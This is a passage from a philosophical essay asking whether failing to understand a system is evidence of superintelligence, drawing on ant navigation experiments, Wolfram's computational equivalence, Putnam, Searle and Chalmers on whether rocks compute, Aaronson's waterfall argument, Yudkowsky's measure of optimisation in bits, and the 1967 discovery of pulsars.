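In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) described how colonies come to use a shorter path. The standard experiment puts a bridge with two branches between a nest and a food source. Even when the branches are equally long, most of the colony ends up on one of them, and Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) explain why. The first ants choose at random and leave a trail of pheromone, a scent that other ants follow. By chance, slightly more of them take one branch, which then smells more strongly and attracts more ants, who strengthen the trail further.

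When the branches differ in length, the same process usually leads the ants to the shorter one, even though no ant compares the two. If the short branch takes half a minute to cross and the long one takes a minute, an ant on the short branch can mark it twice and be back at the nest by the time an ant on the long branch first reaches the food. New ants leaving the nest therefore meet a stronger scent on the short branch.

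Unlike a planner with a map, a colony using only this method can't switch to the short branch if the experimenter adds it later. By then the long branch carries so much scent that the ants keep taking it.

Bonabeau and colleagues remark that ethologists, who study animal behaviour, are often tempted to assume that complex patterns in a colony need complex individuals. The bridge is a good counterexample. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* makes a similar point about single ants at a fork in a trail, using robots that could not detect a fork, let alone measure its angles. The robots wandered with some tendency to keep going in the same direction, and avoided obstacles. Yet their behaviour at symmetrical and asymmetrical forks was comparable to that of Argentine ants.

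This shows that a simple mechanism would be enough, but not that ants use it. The black garden ant *Lasius niger* also selects the shorter of two paths. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) compared mathematical models with laboratory data and found that U-turns contributed much more to this choice than double marking by early returners. An ant on the long branch may turn back when it finds itself heading well away from the direction it wants. So the individual ant contributes a little more cleverness than the simplest explanation allows, although still not very much.

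Distinguishing between mechanisms takes an experiment in which they predict different results, and desert ants provided one. *Cataglyphis fortis* wanders more than 100 metres across flat, featureless ground in search of food and then walks straight home. It gets its direction from the sky, but how it measured distance was long unknown. It probably isn't measuring effort, because it judges distance well even when carrying heavy loads, and it can't be relying on the sight of the ground moving past, because it also judges distance well in complete darkness. Someone suggested as early as 1904 that ants keep track of their steps, but nobody tested the idea for a century.

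Biologists working near Maharès in Tunisia did so by changing the length of the ants' legs. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps. They then released the ants in a second, longer channel and noted where each one stopped walking straight and began to search for its nest. Afterwards they put the altered ants back in the nest, waited for them to return to the feeder, and repeated the test. Each figure below is the median for 25 ants.

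| Legs | Altered at the feeder, halfway through the trip | Already altered on the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal (for comparison) | 10.20 m | 10.20 m |

On the way home, the ants on stilts walked five metres too far, and the ants on stumps stopped a little over halfway. When they had also made the outward journey on the altered legs, both groups walked almost exactly the right distance. This is what you would expect if the ants walk home for as many steps as they took to get out, although they presumably don't count in our sense.

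The exact distances fit less well than the overall pattern. High-speed film of other ants showed strides of 13 millimetres on normal legs, 8.6 on stumps and 14.8 on stilts. Ten metres is about 770 normal strides, and the same number would take an ant on stumps about 6.6 metres and one on stilts about 11.4. The ants on stumps walked roughly as far as predicted, but the ants on stilts walked much further. The biologists closed the gap by assuming a walking speed of 0.48 metres a second, though they had timed the ants at 0.29. A later analysis that allowed for body size and walking speed brought the predictions into line. Even without that analysis, I think the second column of the table is hard to explain any other way.

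### Eighty ants and a piano

The most direct comparison with people comes from *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, by Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They gave ants and humans the same task, chosen because both carry large loads efficiently, alone and in groups. Each had to move a large T-shaped load through two narrow slits connecting three chambers. The obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T into the first slit, is wrong.

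According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the researchers scaled the maze to the size of the solvers. They tested ants alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about eighty, and people alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, took part because they mistook the T for food. Some groups of people wore surgical masks and sunglasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture, so that they could communicate only by pulling, as the ants mostly did.

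Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, reports from the paper that small groups of ants succeeded about half the time, and that large groups always succeeded if they had enough tries. Single people solved it in under 13 attempts about 60 per cent of the time. Groups of people who could talk did so about 75 per cent of the time, and silent groups about 17 per cent. People did better than ants on average, but the best ants did better than the worst people.

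A simulation suggests that eighty ants can slide a T-shaped load along a wall, back it out of a dead end and work it through the gap without any of them having a plan. In the simulation, an ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly goes along with the load's movement. These rules closely reproduce the real ants' performance. With many ants pulling, no newcomer can change the direction much, so the load keeps going, and when it meets a wall it slides along until it reaches an opening. This persistence works as a short-term memory that the group has but individual ants lack. Giancotti connects this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension".

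Ant groups can do something that resembles preparation. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* describes 18 trials in which researchers blocked a corridor three centimetres long with 70 to 75 beads. The ants had to remove most of the beads before they could get a large piece of food through.

Simple underlying rules do not make any of this fake. Neurons follow fairly simple rules too, and people are still intelligent. Ants are not superintelligent because they don't perform well enough. Bostrom's definition requires results far beyond ours in virtually all domains of interest, and people outperform ants, on average, even at moving bulky objects. We can judge this from what ants achieve, without understanding what goes on inside an ant.

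### Does the principle need only a sign of intelligence?

The reductio therefore refutes the claim that incomprehension is enough, but not the claim that it is some evidence, since even a doubling is a change in the right direction. It also has no bearing on whether hidden intelligences exist, because all five lines would be the same if there were one in the next valley.

A defender can reply that the stalagmites are an unfair example, because the principle was meant to apply only to baffling systems that already show some independent sign of intelligence, and stalagmites show none.

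This amendment is sensible and excludes the stalagmites, but not the ants, which show plenty of intelligence and still puzzle the people who study them. Under the amended principle, an entomologist in 2005 who could not work out how desert ants measured distance would have had reason to wonder whether they were more intelligent than she was. The defender can exclude the ants only by requiring a sign of *great* intelligence, such as results that no human can match. That leaves systems like AlphaGo, whose success was already most of the evidence for their intelligence.

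Once a system has done something that suggests superintelligence, our failure to understand how it did it probably adds little evidence. If we start again from odds of one in a million, and a system does something 10,000 times more probable from a superintelligence than from anything else, the odds rise to about 1 in 100. If we also can't understand how the system did it, we can't multiply by 2 as before, because the figure of one half was for systems in general, including boilers and stalagmites. We now need to know how often a very capable system that *isn't* superintelligent baffles us. Such systems probably baffle us most of the time, as chess programs on phones do to many of the players they beat. If they do so four times in five, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and our bafflement raises the odds only from 1 in 100 to 1.25 in 100.

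I think the defender can strengthen the argument by specifying who is baffled and what they have checked. If a woman wins at roulette every night for a month, she may have discovered a way to predict the ball that nobody else can follow, or she may be cheating. The doorman can't explain her wins, but nine in ten ordinary cheats would fool him, so his confusion multiplies the odds of a discovery by only about 1.1. Then the casino takes the wheel apart, replaces the croupier and reviews the film, and she keeps winning. If only one ordinary cheat in a hundred could survive those checks, but a real discovery certainly would, the investigators' confusion multiplies the odds by 100.

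The doorman and the investigators would both say that they don't understand it, but only the investigators have looked for ordinary explanations in ways that would probably have found them. A listener who can't make sense of some static is usually in the doorman's position. The biologists in Tunisia were more like the investigators, and they found that the ants keep track of their steps.

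## Could a storm or a waterfall be thinking in a way we cannot read?

The reductio works only on people who find its conclusion absurd, and some do not. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, holds that swirling fluids and the weather have intelligence, which we overlook because it is so unlike our own. On this view, a thunderstorm would be a better example of hidden intelligence than stalagmites.

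### Wolfram's alien weather

Wolfram's view grew out of experiments with tiny programs. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. If you start with one black cell and write 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. Further down, much of the pattern looks random enough that people use rule 30 to generate pseudorandom numbers.

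Another rule of the same size, rule 110, is universal, or Turing-complete. Universality turns up in so many simple systems that Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), proposed a general law, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which almost all processes that are not obviously simple "can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication". He thinks there is one top level of sophistication and that nearly everything complicated has reached it, whereas most people would expect storms to rank near the bottom and brains near the top. He has grown more certain of the principle, though he allows that observation could still show part of it to be wrong.

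In *Intelligence in the Universe*, a section of the same book, Wolfram concludes that if intelligence is the ability to do sophisticated computation, then it is everywhere. He then asks whether true intelligence needs something more, such as learning, adaptation or abstraction, but finds all three in things nobody calls intelligent. A stream that wears a channel into rock retains an effect of its past, and the channel alters how the water flows later. A fluid moving round an obstacle adapts, in a sense, by minimising the energy it dissipates. He guesses that no general definition of intelligence will include us and exclude fluids unless it brings in specific details of human intelligence.

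Twenty years later Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), imagined a spacecraft that finds a planet with a swirling pattern like Jupiter's Great Red Spot. The craft sends in a probe, the pattern changes slightly, the craft sends another probe, and soon the two are having something like a conversation. The craft then flies to Earth and exchanges signals with a mobile-phone mast. In both places a physical process responds to what the craft sends. Wolfram argues that if we call what happens on Earth intelligence, we should call the swirls intelligent too.

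That both are "just physics" doesn't settle much, since a working watch and a smashed one both obey physics. The argument has to rest on Wolfram's principle. Wolfram concedes that there is "no obvious way" to attribute purposes or intentions to the weather's computations, which is why he calls the weather an *alien* intelligence. He pictures minds and other processes as spread out in an abstract space of all possible computations, where other people are close to us, dogs are further off and the weather is much further still. Our idea of excitement might apply to dogs, but the weather may be too distant for us to understand or communicate with at all. Science can shorten such distances, though, as it did when people used mathematics to make sense of the planets.

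He accepts that an ordinary storm might have a mind we cannot read, but his principle doesn't support the claim that the storm is *super*intelligent. If there is only one top level and we are on it, the storm is at best our equal. A chess champion and a beginner are also equals by this measure, which suggests that it doesn't capture how well something performs, the subject of Bostrom's definition.

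It is also hard to say what would count as evidence for Wolfram's view of the storm. He imagines explorers who get an electrical storm on another planet to charge a battery. He writes that this can be described prosaically, as finding a phenomenon and putting it to use, or "more colorfully", as meeting an alien intelligence and bringing back its technology. We would expect the same charge in the battery under both descriptions, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

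Even if a process "can be viewed as" a computation, it may not be one. People often model rivers and planetary systems on computers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* warns that it doesn't follow that the river is computing anything. Anyone who claims that a storm computes needs to explain when an object really carries out a computation.

### A rock that does arithmetic

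In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object carries out every program of a certain simple kind. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running any program, including whatever the brain runs.

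Neither Putnam nor Searle believed that walls think. Putnam was attacking the theory that having a mind is just running the right program. If a rock runs every program, then under that theory it has a mind, so he concluded that the theory was wrong. In this paper, Searle was attacking the view that the brain is a digital computer. He argued that if walls are computers too, we learn nothing about how the brain works by calling it one. But a defender of hidden minds can keep the theory that Putnam rejected and accept that the rock thinks. On that view, the waterfall may be having profound thoughts that we can't follow because we lack the labels that match its physical states to the steps of a program.

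A program and a rock warming in the morning sun can illustrate how the labelling works. The program squares a number and adds one. Given 12, it passes through the states 12, 144 and 145.

| Time | Temperature of the rock | Labels for the input 12 | Labels for the input 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10 °C | 12 | 13 |
| 9:10 | 11 °C | 144 | 169 |
| 9:20 | 12 °C | 145 | 170 |

Under the first set of labels, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order and arrived at 145, while under the second it has computed 170 in the same twenty minutes. A longer program needs only a longer table, and if the program returns to an earlier state, we give two temperatures the same label. Putnam's proof requires only that the object never be in exactly the same total physical state twice, and he thought the changing radiation reaching every object ensures this.

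### Inputs that never came

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, David Chalmers (1996) replied that this labelling matches only one run of the program and leaves out what the program would do under other conditions. If a cloud had covered the sun at 9:10, a calculator running the program would still have gone from 144 to 145. The rock would have cooled to 10 °C, which under our labels means going from 144 back to 12, a step the program doesn't contain.

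For Chalmers, an object implements a program only if it *would* also have made the right transitions in cases that didn't arise. If somebody had typed 13 into a computer running the program, the computer would have produced 169. Nobody can type 13 into the rock. We can only write another column of labels, while the rock warms exactly as before. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did, and it would not be a thinking thing.

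Chalmers then found a partial way around his own condition. An object meets it for every program that takes no input if it has a clock, which reliably ticks through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. (Marks on a rock would do for a dial.) Programs with input are harder, but an object can meet the condition for those too if it also records everything it receives and gives the right outputs. In one of his examples, a machine prints zero whatever number you enter, and a second machine does the same but first checks whether the number is prime. If you add a dial and a recorder to the first machine, it counts as carrying out the prime check, which is plainly wrong.

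To fix this, Chalmers divides each state into parts. A real computer's state has many parts, such as memory cells, and each part changes in a way that depends on the others. He therefore requires the object to have a separate region for each part and to behave correctly for every combination of the parts' states. An object could still meet this requirement trivially if every part recorded the whole previous state, but with three parts the records would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, so no actual rock or waterfall can be doing this. Chalmers admits that it remains logically possible, and that his definition needs a further condition, which he could not specify.

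Searle had already granted that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that everything runs every program. His deeper complaint was that a physical state counts as a 0, or as 144, only because some observer treats it that way. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, still argue that the physical facts alone do not determine where a system ends or which differences in it count as distinct states. Chalmers can accept much of this and still hold that, although an observer chooses which description to try on an object, the observer does not decide whether the object fits it.

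Sutter and colleagues published a more awkward result about neural networks in 2025. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), they showed that if we allow labels of unlimited complexity, any network that solves a task and meets a few minimal conditions carries out *every* algorithm for that task. The match holds even when we ask what would have happened had some internal step gone differently, so counterfactuals alone don't rule out contrived labels. But these labels are so convoluted that Sutter and colleagues had great trouble finding them, despite having proved that the labels exist.

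*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests judging labels by how well they predict new cases. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether both pairs match or neither does. If the child succeeds by comparing each pair and then comparing the answers, we should expect the child to succeed when two arrows replace the faces. A contrived set of labels that fits the child's past answers gives us no basis for predicting how the child will do with arrows.

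### Taking the waterfall away

Scott Aaronson studies computational complexity, which concerns how much time and memory problems require. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, he asks what would happen if we tried to use a waterfall to help us play chess. We would have to translate the board position into a starting state of the water, let the water fall, and translate its final state into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any reasonable translation would itself amount to solving the chess problem.

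Aaronson turns this into a test. He conjectures that for any chess program that can consult a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well, uses similar amounts of time and memory, and never consults it. If so, the waterfall doesn't help choose the moves, because the labelling already does all the computation required.

A child who knows the names of the squares and nothing else about chess would lose to most adults, but she can beat them by typing positions into a good chess program on a phone and reading out its moves. We can establish that the phone makes the difference without knowing how the program chooses those moves. The same test works on systems we don't understand, which makes it useful for the argument from incomprehension.

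The child matters because she couldn't have found the moves herself. Complexity theorists set a similar condition when they compare problems by translating one into another. If the translator is strong enough to solve the first problem unaided, it doesn't need a solution to the second, and every problem then counts as translatable into every other. Aaronson applies the same restriction to the waterfall, so the claim that it plays chess means something only if the translator is too weak to play chess itself.

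This remains a conjecture. Aaronson offers no proof, and says that nobody could be sure what the translation would look like without detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. He also anticipates the objection that using the word "reasonable" assumes the conclusion. He answers that every computational problem presupposes some way of writing down its inputs and outputs. For example, if we wrote each whole number as a list of its prime factors, factoring would become trivial, but we would have learned nothing about it.

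*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* (Manheim, 2024) makes the waterfall look even less useful. If we match the first step of any program with the number 1, the second with 2, and so on, a list of whole numbers "runs" the program as well as any rock does. We could replace the three temperatures in the table above with 1, 2 and 3 and lose nothing. Whoever wrote the labels did the arithmetic when working out 144 and 145.

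A commenter on Manheim's post objected that the labels are only an interpretation, and that the popcorn (another of the examples) does the same thing whether or not anyone writes them down. Manheim replied that a static table of answers computes nothing either, and that the computing happened when somebody made the table. Another commenter thought "refuting" was too strong, since nobody has a complete theory of which objects compute what. Manheim conceded that it might be, but stood by his case against the specific claims about walls and popcorn.

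### What if there is only one run?

Aaronson's test, like Chalmers's condition, concerns what happens across many inputs. Contrived labels can still match a single run, as the rock's did, and some philosophers think this is enough to pose a problem. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, points out that once we fix a program's input, all its branches reduce to a single path. We can then label a car's successive milometer readings so that they follow that path.

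Bishop imagines a robot that looks at a red square and reports its colour, and supposes for the sake of argument that its program gives it an experience of red. He then deletes, one at a time, the branches of the program that this input never triggers. The robot behaves exactly as before, though by the end its program can follow only one path. If the experience has gone by then, it must have faded at some deletion, but Bishop finds it implausible that removing something the robot never used could change its experience. If he is right, a theory on which programs produce experience can't exclude the milometer by appealing to what would have happened with other inputs.

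How a system would have responded to other inputs matters to its intelligence, even if it perhaps has no bearing on what the system feels. Bishop's objection may therefore protect a claim about the waterfall's feelings, but not one about its intelligence. The clockwork robot will say "red" even if we show it a green square, and a postcard with forty good chess moves written on it plays a perfect game only if the opponent makes the expected replies. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts only independent outputs to distinct inputs, so a wall scores roughly zero however we relabel its molecules.

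We could test whether a waterfall plays chess if we decided in advance which movements of the water stood for which moves. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Putnam assigns these labels after the event (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes his reply). If we choose the labels after the water has fallen, we can make any waterfall produce a brilliant move, so that result is equally likely whether or not something in the water can play chess. If we instead published a simple code in advance, we could try ten positions, each with thirty legal moves of which only one is good. A waterfall that picked moves at random would find all ten good moves about once in 600 trillion attempts. If a waterfall passed this test, we would have excellent evidence that something in it could play chess, even if we never found out how.

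### From computing to achieving

If Wolfram's principle is true, the weather is probably capable of universal computation, which means it could carry out any computation if somebody could arrange every gust and eddy correctly at the start. Nobody has done so, and the air performs whatever computation its actual gusts and eddies produce. Similarly, a phone can play chess, but it doesn't while it is switched off. A storm's universality is therefore not evidence that it is performing any particular computation, such as designing a spacecraft.

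Even if we knew which computation a system was performing, we would not know whether it was achieving anything. Suppose a chess program searches millions of positions for the best move, and we change one instruction so that it plays the worst move instead. It computes just as much as before but loses to everybody. No measure of how sophisticated its computations are would distinguish the two versions, but anyone who watched them play could do so within a few moves.

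Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so we need a goal against which to judge how well the storm is doing. Wolfram's concession that he sees no obvious purposes in the weather therefore matters more than it seems to. If we can't name anything the storm is trying to bring about, we have no grounds for saying that it does this better than we could. The nearest thing to a goal in his account is a fluid's tendency to minimise the energy it dissipates. Whether a regularity like that should count as a goal depends on how we could recognise a goal without knowing in advance what it was.

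## How can intelligence be recognised when its goals are unknown?

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a case where we know the goal, a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess for both. This makes it unclear what he believes about Kasparov that he doesn't also believe about Mr. G.

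Yudkowsky answers that he expects Kasparov to win. This prediction doesn't specify any of the moves, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it. He can likewise predict that his friend will get him to the airport without predicting the turns, wherever the drive starts. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the roads.

Yudkowsky uses the general term "optimisation" for steering towards outcomes that rank high by some goal and would be rare by chance. Intelligence is one kind of optimisation and natural selection is another. A reader pointed out that if you set a thermostat to 20 °C, you can predict the room's temperature all winter, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and the number of guests. Nobody would call the thermostat intelligent. It reaches one outcome in one kind of situation,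 whereas Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient and works across many domains.

### Pinballs and coins

Another reader asked whether gravity is a genius, since nobody can calculate a pinball's path but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. But the ball can't take a detour. If a ridge is in the way, the ball stays behind it, because it can't roll up a little in order to roll down a lot later. A driver heading south who comes to a closed road will go north for a mile to get around it.

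We also predict the ball differently, by working out where it will finish from its tendency to move downwards wherever it is. In principle we could do the same with Kasparov if we knew how likely he was to play each move in every possible position. Nobody knows that, but we can still predict the result because we know he is trying to win.

The fair coin from *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* is a harder case, because no slope explains why its total is predictable. But a thousand tosses can come out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different orders, and about 99.86 per cent of those orders contain between 450 and 550 heads. A prediction that the total will fall in that range is almost certain to be right because it rules out so few of the possible orders. Predicting arrival at the airport rules out much more, since the airport is one destination among thousands.

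The commenter who raised the coin also suggested dropping the unpredictable steps from the account. He seems to be right about measuring optimisation, because the measure depends only on how small the target was.

### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky turns the size of the target into a number. We list all the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one that happened. Then

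bits of optimisation = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets the best one, the ratio of possible outcomes to those at least as good is 1,024, or 2¹⁰, so the agent scores 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the example of the second-best outcome out of eight. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the ratio is 4 and the score is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the proportion of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

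When some outcomes are more likely than others, we replace the count with the default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if nobody is steering. For the total of the thousand tosses, this probability is 0.9986, so the score is about 0.002 bits.

The score depends heavily on that default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The commenter also imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another, so the second-best of three outcomes earns the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A high score therefore shows that a result was remarkable, but we can't credit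 the agent with much ability until we know what it had to work with.

A high score isn't always evidence for an optimiser, either. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the bits measure only how improbable so good a result would be without an optimiser, which is one part of the likelihood ratio. If we knew that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of exactly 10 bits would be evidence against there being one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts. Likewise, a program that beats every club player and loses to every grandmaster plays far better than chance, but its results are strong evidence that it isn't a superintelligence trying to win.

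### Paying for a guess about the goal

The formula needs a ranking of outcomes, which we don't have for an unknown mind. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a jumbled sequence of heads and tails. About a billion sequences are possible, so a mind that wanted exactly this one has achieved 30 bits, but we could invent such a mind for any sequence.

To avoid inventing a goal to fit any outcome, Yudkowsky counts the goal's description as part of the description of the outcome. Picking out one ordering from a billion takes about 30 bits. Supposing that a mind wanted that ordering doesn't shorten the description, because specifying the goal takes just as many bits. Attributing a goal is justified only if it makes the total description shorter.

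Suppose we follow a stranger's car on five mornings in a town with 1,024 places where it is equally likely to stop. It takes a different route each time but always ends up at the same warehouse. Listing the five destinations separately would take 50 bits, or 10 bits each. If we assume that the driver wants to reach the warehouse, we only need to name it once, which takes 10 bits. This saves 40 bits, minus the bits needed to state the assumption that the car has a driver with a goal.

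We should also infer a goal only if no description without goals explains the behaviour better. We don't need a goal to explain a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" covers the facts. A tram that stops at the same depot every morning is as predictable as a driver who goes there, but the rails explain where the tram goes. If we dig up the street, the driver will go round the hole, while the tram will stop at it. In Yudkowsky's account, goals explain behaviour best when our interference makes the steps unpredictable but leaves a narrow outcome as predictable as before.

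Someone who thinks Wolfram's storm has a mind could study half of the storm's history, name an outcome that would be rare for moving air, and check whether the storm reaches it in the other half, after the surrounding winds have changed. Until somebody names such an outcome, the storm is like the jumbled coin tosses.

### A machine of unknown purpose

This makes recognising intelligence depend on guessing its goal, but Yudkowsky noticed an apparent exception. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a metal machine with dozens of perfectly meshed gears turning inside it and large currents flowing through high-temperature superconducting cables. He doesn't know what the machine is for, but he feels sure that something intelligent made it.

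His explanation is that the parts solve problems that many different goals share. Gears transmit force and cables carry electricity, which is useful whatever the force or electricity is for. Most shapes would jam or fly apart if you turned them against each other. Metal keeps its form for a long time, which is useful to anyone whose goals stay roughly the same. We can rank the gears by how well they mesh without knowing how to rank the machine's final results, so we can apply the measure in bits to the parts even when we can't apply it to the whole.

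This works only for goals with some order in them. An agent whose goals varied randomly from place to place and moment to moment would have no use for durable metal, since whatever it built would be wrong an instant later. Any arrangement of matter, whether dust on a desk or a set of gears, would be equally likely to be its work, so we could never recognise it. Yudkowsky adds that it could never achieve anything either.

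Defenders of the argument from incomprehension face a problem if they say that a superintelligence might have goals of any kind. The more kinds of goal they allow, the less any particular observation can favour their hypothesis. If they consider every kind equally likely, static is no better evidence of a hidden composer than silence or birdsong.

### Watches, beehives and rocks

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had reinvented the watchmaker argument. The clergyman William Paley argued in 1802 that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker, and that living things, being just as intricate, must have a maker too. Darwin later explained this intricacy without a maker.

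Another reader defended Yudkowsky by saying that Paley was right that organisms are highly optimised and wrong only about what had optimised them. That seems a fair reply, but it means that meshed gears are evidence of optimisation and only indirectly of intelligence. Young planthoppers, which are small jumping insects, have toothed gears that keep their hind legs in step, and these gears evolved by natural selection.

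In *Detecting Intelligence*, Montañez argues that if the Turing test can reveal a mind through typed words, similar tests might reveal one through organisms. He lists the springs, gears and compasses that biologists have found in living things. Some object that we know how evolution made these. He replies that we also know how every transistor in a computer works, so if knowing the mechanism ruled out intelligence, no computer could be intelligent.

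When a computer solves new problems in many domains, its transistors solve them, and learning how they work doesn't make the solutions any worse. With the planthopper, there is a different question, whether anybody had to think of the gears, and natural selection explains how they could arise without anybody thinking of them.

Montañez also argues that the unfamiliarity of a mind can cause only one kind of error. A test that looks for things people would make might miss a mind very unlike ours, but this unfamiliarity wouldn't cause a mindless process to pass. The planthopper suggests that he is too optimistic, since its meshed gears evolved by natural selection but would pass a test that treats such gears as evidence of an engineer.

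A rough way to tell them apart is to check whether they reproduce. Natural selection works on things that reproduce, and as one commenter pointed out, hammers don't. A planthopper has parents, so its gears could have improved a little in each generation. If nothing like the alien machine reproduces, something else must have made it, though that maker might not be very clever. A beehive doesn't reproduce on its own either, and its six-sided cells hold a lot of honey for the wax used, but natural selection shaped the bees that build it. As with the ants, we would have to see how the builders cope with new problems before crediting them with much intelligence of their own.

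We also have to know what nature produces without intelligence. A reader asked whether visitors from space would mistake a beach for a machine, since the grains are often nearly spherical and don't seem to wear down. They wouldn't if they knew about waves. Complexity is a poor guide, because describing the position of every grain in a heap of mud would take an enormous amount of information, yet mud forms by itself all the time. A salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron, with twelve five-sided faces, can be described in a sentence, but it would be very strong evidence that somebody had cut it, because salt grows in cubes.

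How improbable something is also depends on where it is. People are common on Earth and stars form readily in clouds of hydrogen, but finding either in the other's place would be astonishing.

In a 2014 LessWrong discussion about whether we could detect an intelligence from its effects alone, someone raised the difficulty that we could see a rock as a mind whose goal is to go on existing and which has therefore decided to be hard. But the default probability that a piece of granite will still be there tomorrow is nearly 1, so it achieves almost no bits by surviving. We can also describe the facts without mentioning a goal, by saying that the crystals in the rock hold together tightly. And the rock does nothing new if we interfere. If we put it in a stream that wears it away, it stays there, whereas a mouse that wanted to go on existing would get out of the water.

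The person who started that discussion was not satisfied with answers about shared problems, because he wanted a method that doesn't rely on resemblance to humans. His worry is reasonable, since we recognise only solutions to problems we have already met. For example, an engineer in 1800 would have admired the gears in the alien machine but mistaken the superconducting cables for ordinary wire.

### Structure that nobody can perceive

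Gwern suggested some tests for this kind of blindness when Manheim wondered about music that sounds like static. The easiest case is when somebody can decode the static. An encrypted letter, for example, looks like noise, but its owner can decrypt it in front of anyone who doubts that it is a letter. When no such demonstration is possible, we can check whether other superintelligences or algorithms can predict or compress the static.

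Prediction is the simpler of these to understand. Suppose we turn the static into a string of zeros and ones and have a program guess each digit from the ones before it. If the digits are random, the program will get about half right. If it gets 600 out of 1,000 right, a result that would happen by chance about once in seven billion attempts, we can be confident that the static has some structure, even if no listener can hear any.

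Compression works as a test for structure because there are far fewer short files than long ones. No method can shorten even one in 500 strings of random digits by ten digits or more. If a method shortened a million-digit recording by one per cent, it would remove 10,000 digits, which would be extremely unlikely if the recording were noise. But we have to choose the method before we see the recording, because otherwise we could build a compressor with the whole recording stored inside it.

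A failure in these tests means less than a success. A good cipher produces text that nobody can compress without the key, and the digits from Wolfram's rule 30 appear random in most tests, although a single line describes how to generate them. But a success shows only that there is structure, which is much less than intelligence, since even the hum of a badly shielded cable compresses very well.

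Gwern also suggests testing whether the structure has any effect. Neural networks that classify pictures rely partly on patterns that people can't see. We know these patterns are real because the networks do worse when researchers erase them. A similar test for the music would be to scramble the supposedly brilliant parts, keeping the volume and mixture of pitches the same, and play both versions to whatever audience can supposedly appreciate the piece. If that audience reliably prefers the original without knowing which is which, the scrambled parts matter to it. If it can't tell the versions apart, the defender of the hidden composer needs to find a different audience, and until then the rest of us have no reason to accept that the music is brilliant.

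### The pulses of 1967

Astronomers had to apply this reasoning when a radio telescope at Cambridge picked up a signal that seemed too regular to be natural. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, Jocelyn Bell Burnell (1979) recounts her part in the discovery. As a doctoral student, she helped build the telescope, which covered four and a half acres, so that her supervisor Antony Hewish could look for quasars. The telescope produced 96 feet of paper chart a day, which she analysed by eye. After six or eight weeks she noticed a bit of "scruff" that looked like neither a quasar nor interference from Earth, and she remembered seeing it before from the same patch of sky.

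At the end of November she caught it on a faster recorder and found a series of pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Hewish's first reaction was that people must be making them. The next steps were all attempts to show that he was right, or that the equipment was at fault:

- The source kept time with the stars, which return to the same position about four minutes earlier each day. Almost nothing on Earth does that, except other astronomers.
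- She and Hewish ruled out radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large corrugated metal building nearby.
- Two colleagues picked up the pulses with a different telescope and receiver.
- Another colleague measured how much later the low frequencies arrived than the high ones. Thin gas between the stars causes this delay, and its size put the source far outside the solar system but inside our galaxy.

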